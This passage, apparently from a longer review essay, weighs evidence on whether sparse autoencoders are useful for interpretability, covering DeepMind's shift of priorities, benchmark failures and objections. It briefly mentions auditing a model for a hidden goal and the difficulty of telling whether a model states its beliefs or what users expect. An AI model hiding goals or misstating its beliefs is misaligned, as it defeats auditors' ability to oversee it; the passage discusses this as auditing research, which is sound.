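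By November 2026, Barez and colleagues were listing pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations. Their survey also has a separate section on feature instability across seeds, which it counts among the failures of SAEs. DeepMind's decision clearly mattered, and Shah and Farquhar believe it significantly influenced researchers elsewhere, but the field has not settled on one programme.

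### The case for judging methods by useful tasks

The best argument for DeepMind's approach is that a task with a strong baseline would have exposed the lack of clear progress sooner. For more than a year, researchers could report progress because reconstruction kept improving, but Kantamneni and colleagues later found no significant trend in how well newer dictionaries detect concepts. Such a task also remains useful after a failure, because researchers can run the same test on later dictionaries. For example, Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiment became part of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs.

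Moving from a few failed tasks to a change of priorities is still a bigger step than it may look. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that SAEs are a major advance for practical work. If they are, they should beat the baseline on half of all reasonable tasks, and otherwise on only a tenth. These numbers are invented. After *n* independent failures, the odds in favour of a major advance are

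(0.5 / 0.9)ⁿ.

One failure lowers the probability from 50% to 36%, and four would lower it to 9% if they were independent. This fits Smith and colleagues' view that no single result was decisive but that together they were. However, the failures on harmful intent, the 113 datasets, unlearning and steering were not independent, because in all four researchers had chosen the concept in advance. If that is why SAEs did badly, the four results are little more evidence than one, and they are hardly evidence about whether SAEs can discover new concepts.

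Some results were more favorable to SAEs. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov et al. tested dictionaries on the GPT-2 task of completing sentences about Mary and John. Gated and TopK dictionaries were competitive with supervised features at separating the relevant concepts and controlling the model's answer. This is a simple task on a small model, so it fits the Google DeepMind team's complaint that successes tend to be niche. The team also mentions work in which SAEs seemed better at spotting personal information, although they did worse when the data were only in English.

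### The case that detection was the wrong test

A reader commenting on the post by Smith and colleagues points out that the model's concept may differ slightly from the benchmark's. A dictionary could capture the model's version of "harmful intent" perfectly and still lose to a probe fitted to the benchmark's labels. The reader suggests predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse. Smith and colleagues partly concede the point in the post, where they say they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a probe on unfamiliar data.

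This weakens the harmful-intent test as evidence about how well SAEs describe a model. The test still counts against using SAEs as detectors, because a company that wants to block harmful requests has to detect what it defines as harmful, even if the model uses a different concept.

Sam Marks of Anthropic, who helped run the auditing game, raised a different objection in the discussion below the post. He attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to problems that nobody anticipated, and more of it to problems that people can name but can't isolate with data. For example, if an auditor doesn't know which answers are true, it is hard to tell whether a model is saying what it believes or what it expects users to believe. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender by inspecting its features and switching some off, without any examples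 that separated gender from profession.

That would be an important use for dictionaries, and comparing them with a well-trained probe does not test it. But the evidence for it is thin. Marks acknowledges that deleting certain tokens also works well on the gender task, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

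*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and objects to making interpretability methods compete with simpler ones such as prompting. Interpretability methods take far more resources than prompting, so the ones that survive a comparison are those that improve a metric, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The DeepMind team accepts part of this. It warns that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching only models that announce their lies, and it concedes that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs. But it still expects that too many researchers will choose such work because they enjoy it.

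Dictionaries can be tested for usefulness without labelled concepts. Google DeepMind counts Anthropic's auditing game as a proxy task because finding a hidden goal is a test of understanding. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* recommends reserving dictionaries for discovery, and even in that role they can be compared with other methods. So far, such comparisons, including the auditing game and AuditBench, have given dictionaries only modest support.

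The objection is right that the evidence available in March 2025 was mostly about known concepts. It is a weaker reason to restore the earlier level of investment, because discovery tests since then haven't shown a large advantage either. DeepMind's decision about where its own researchers should spend their time looks sound. For an auditor, though, a few hours spent reading features in a dictionary that someone else has already trained may be worthwhile, even if another year of research on better features isn't.
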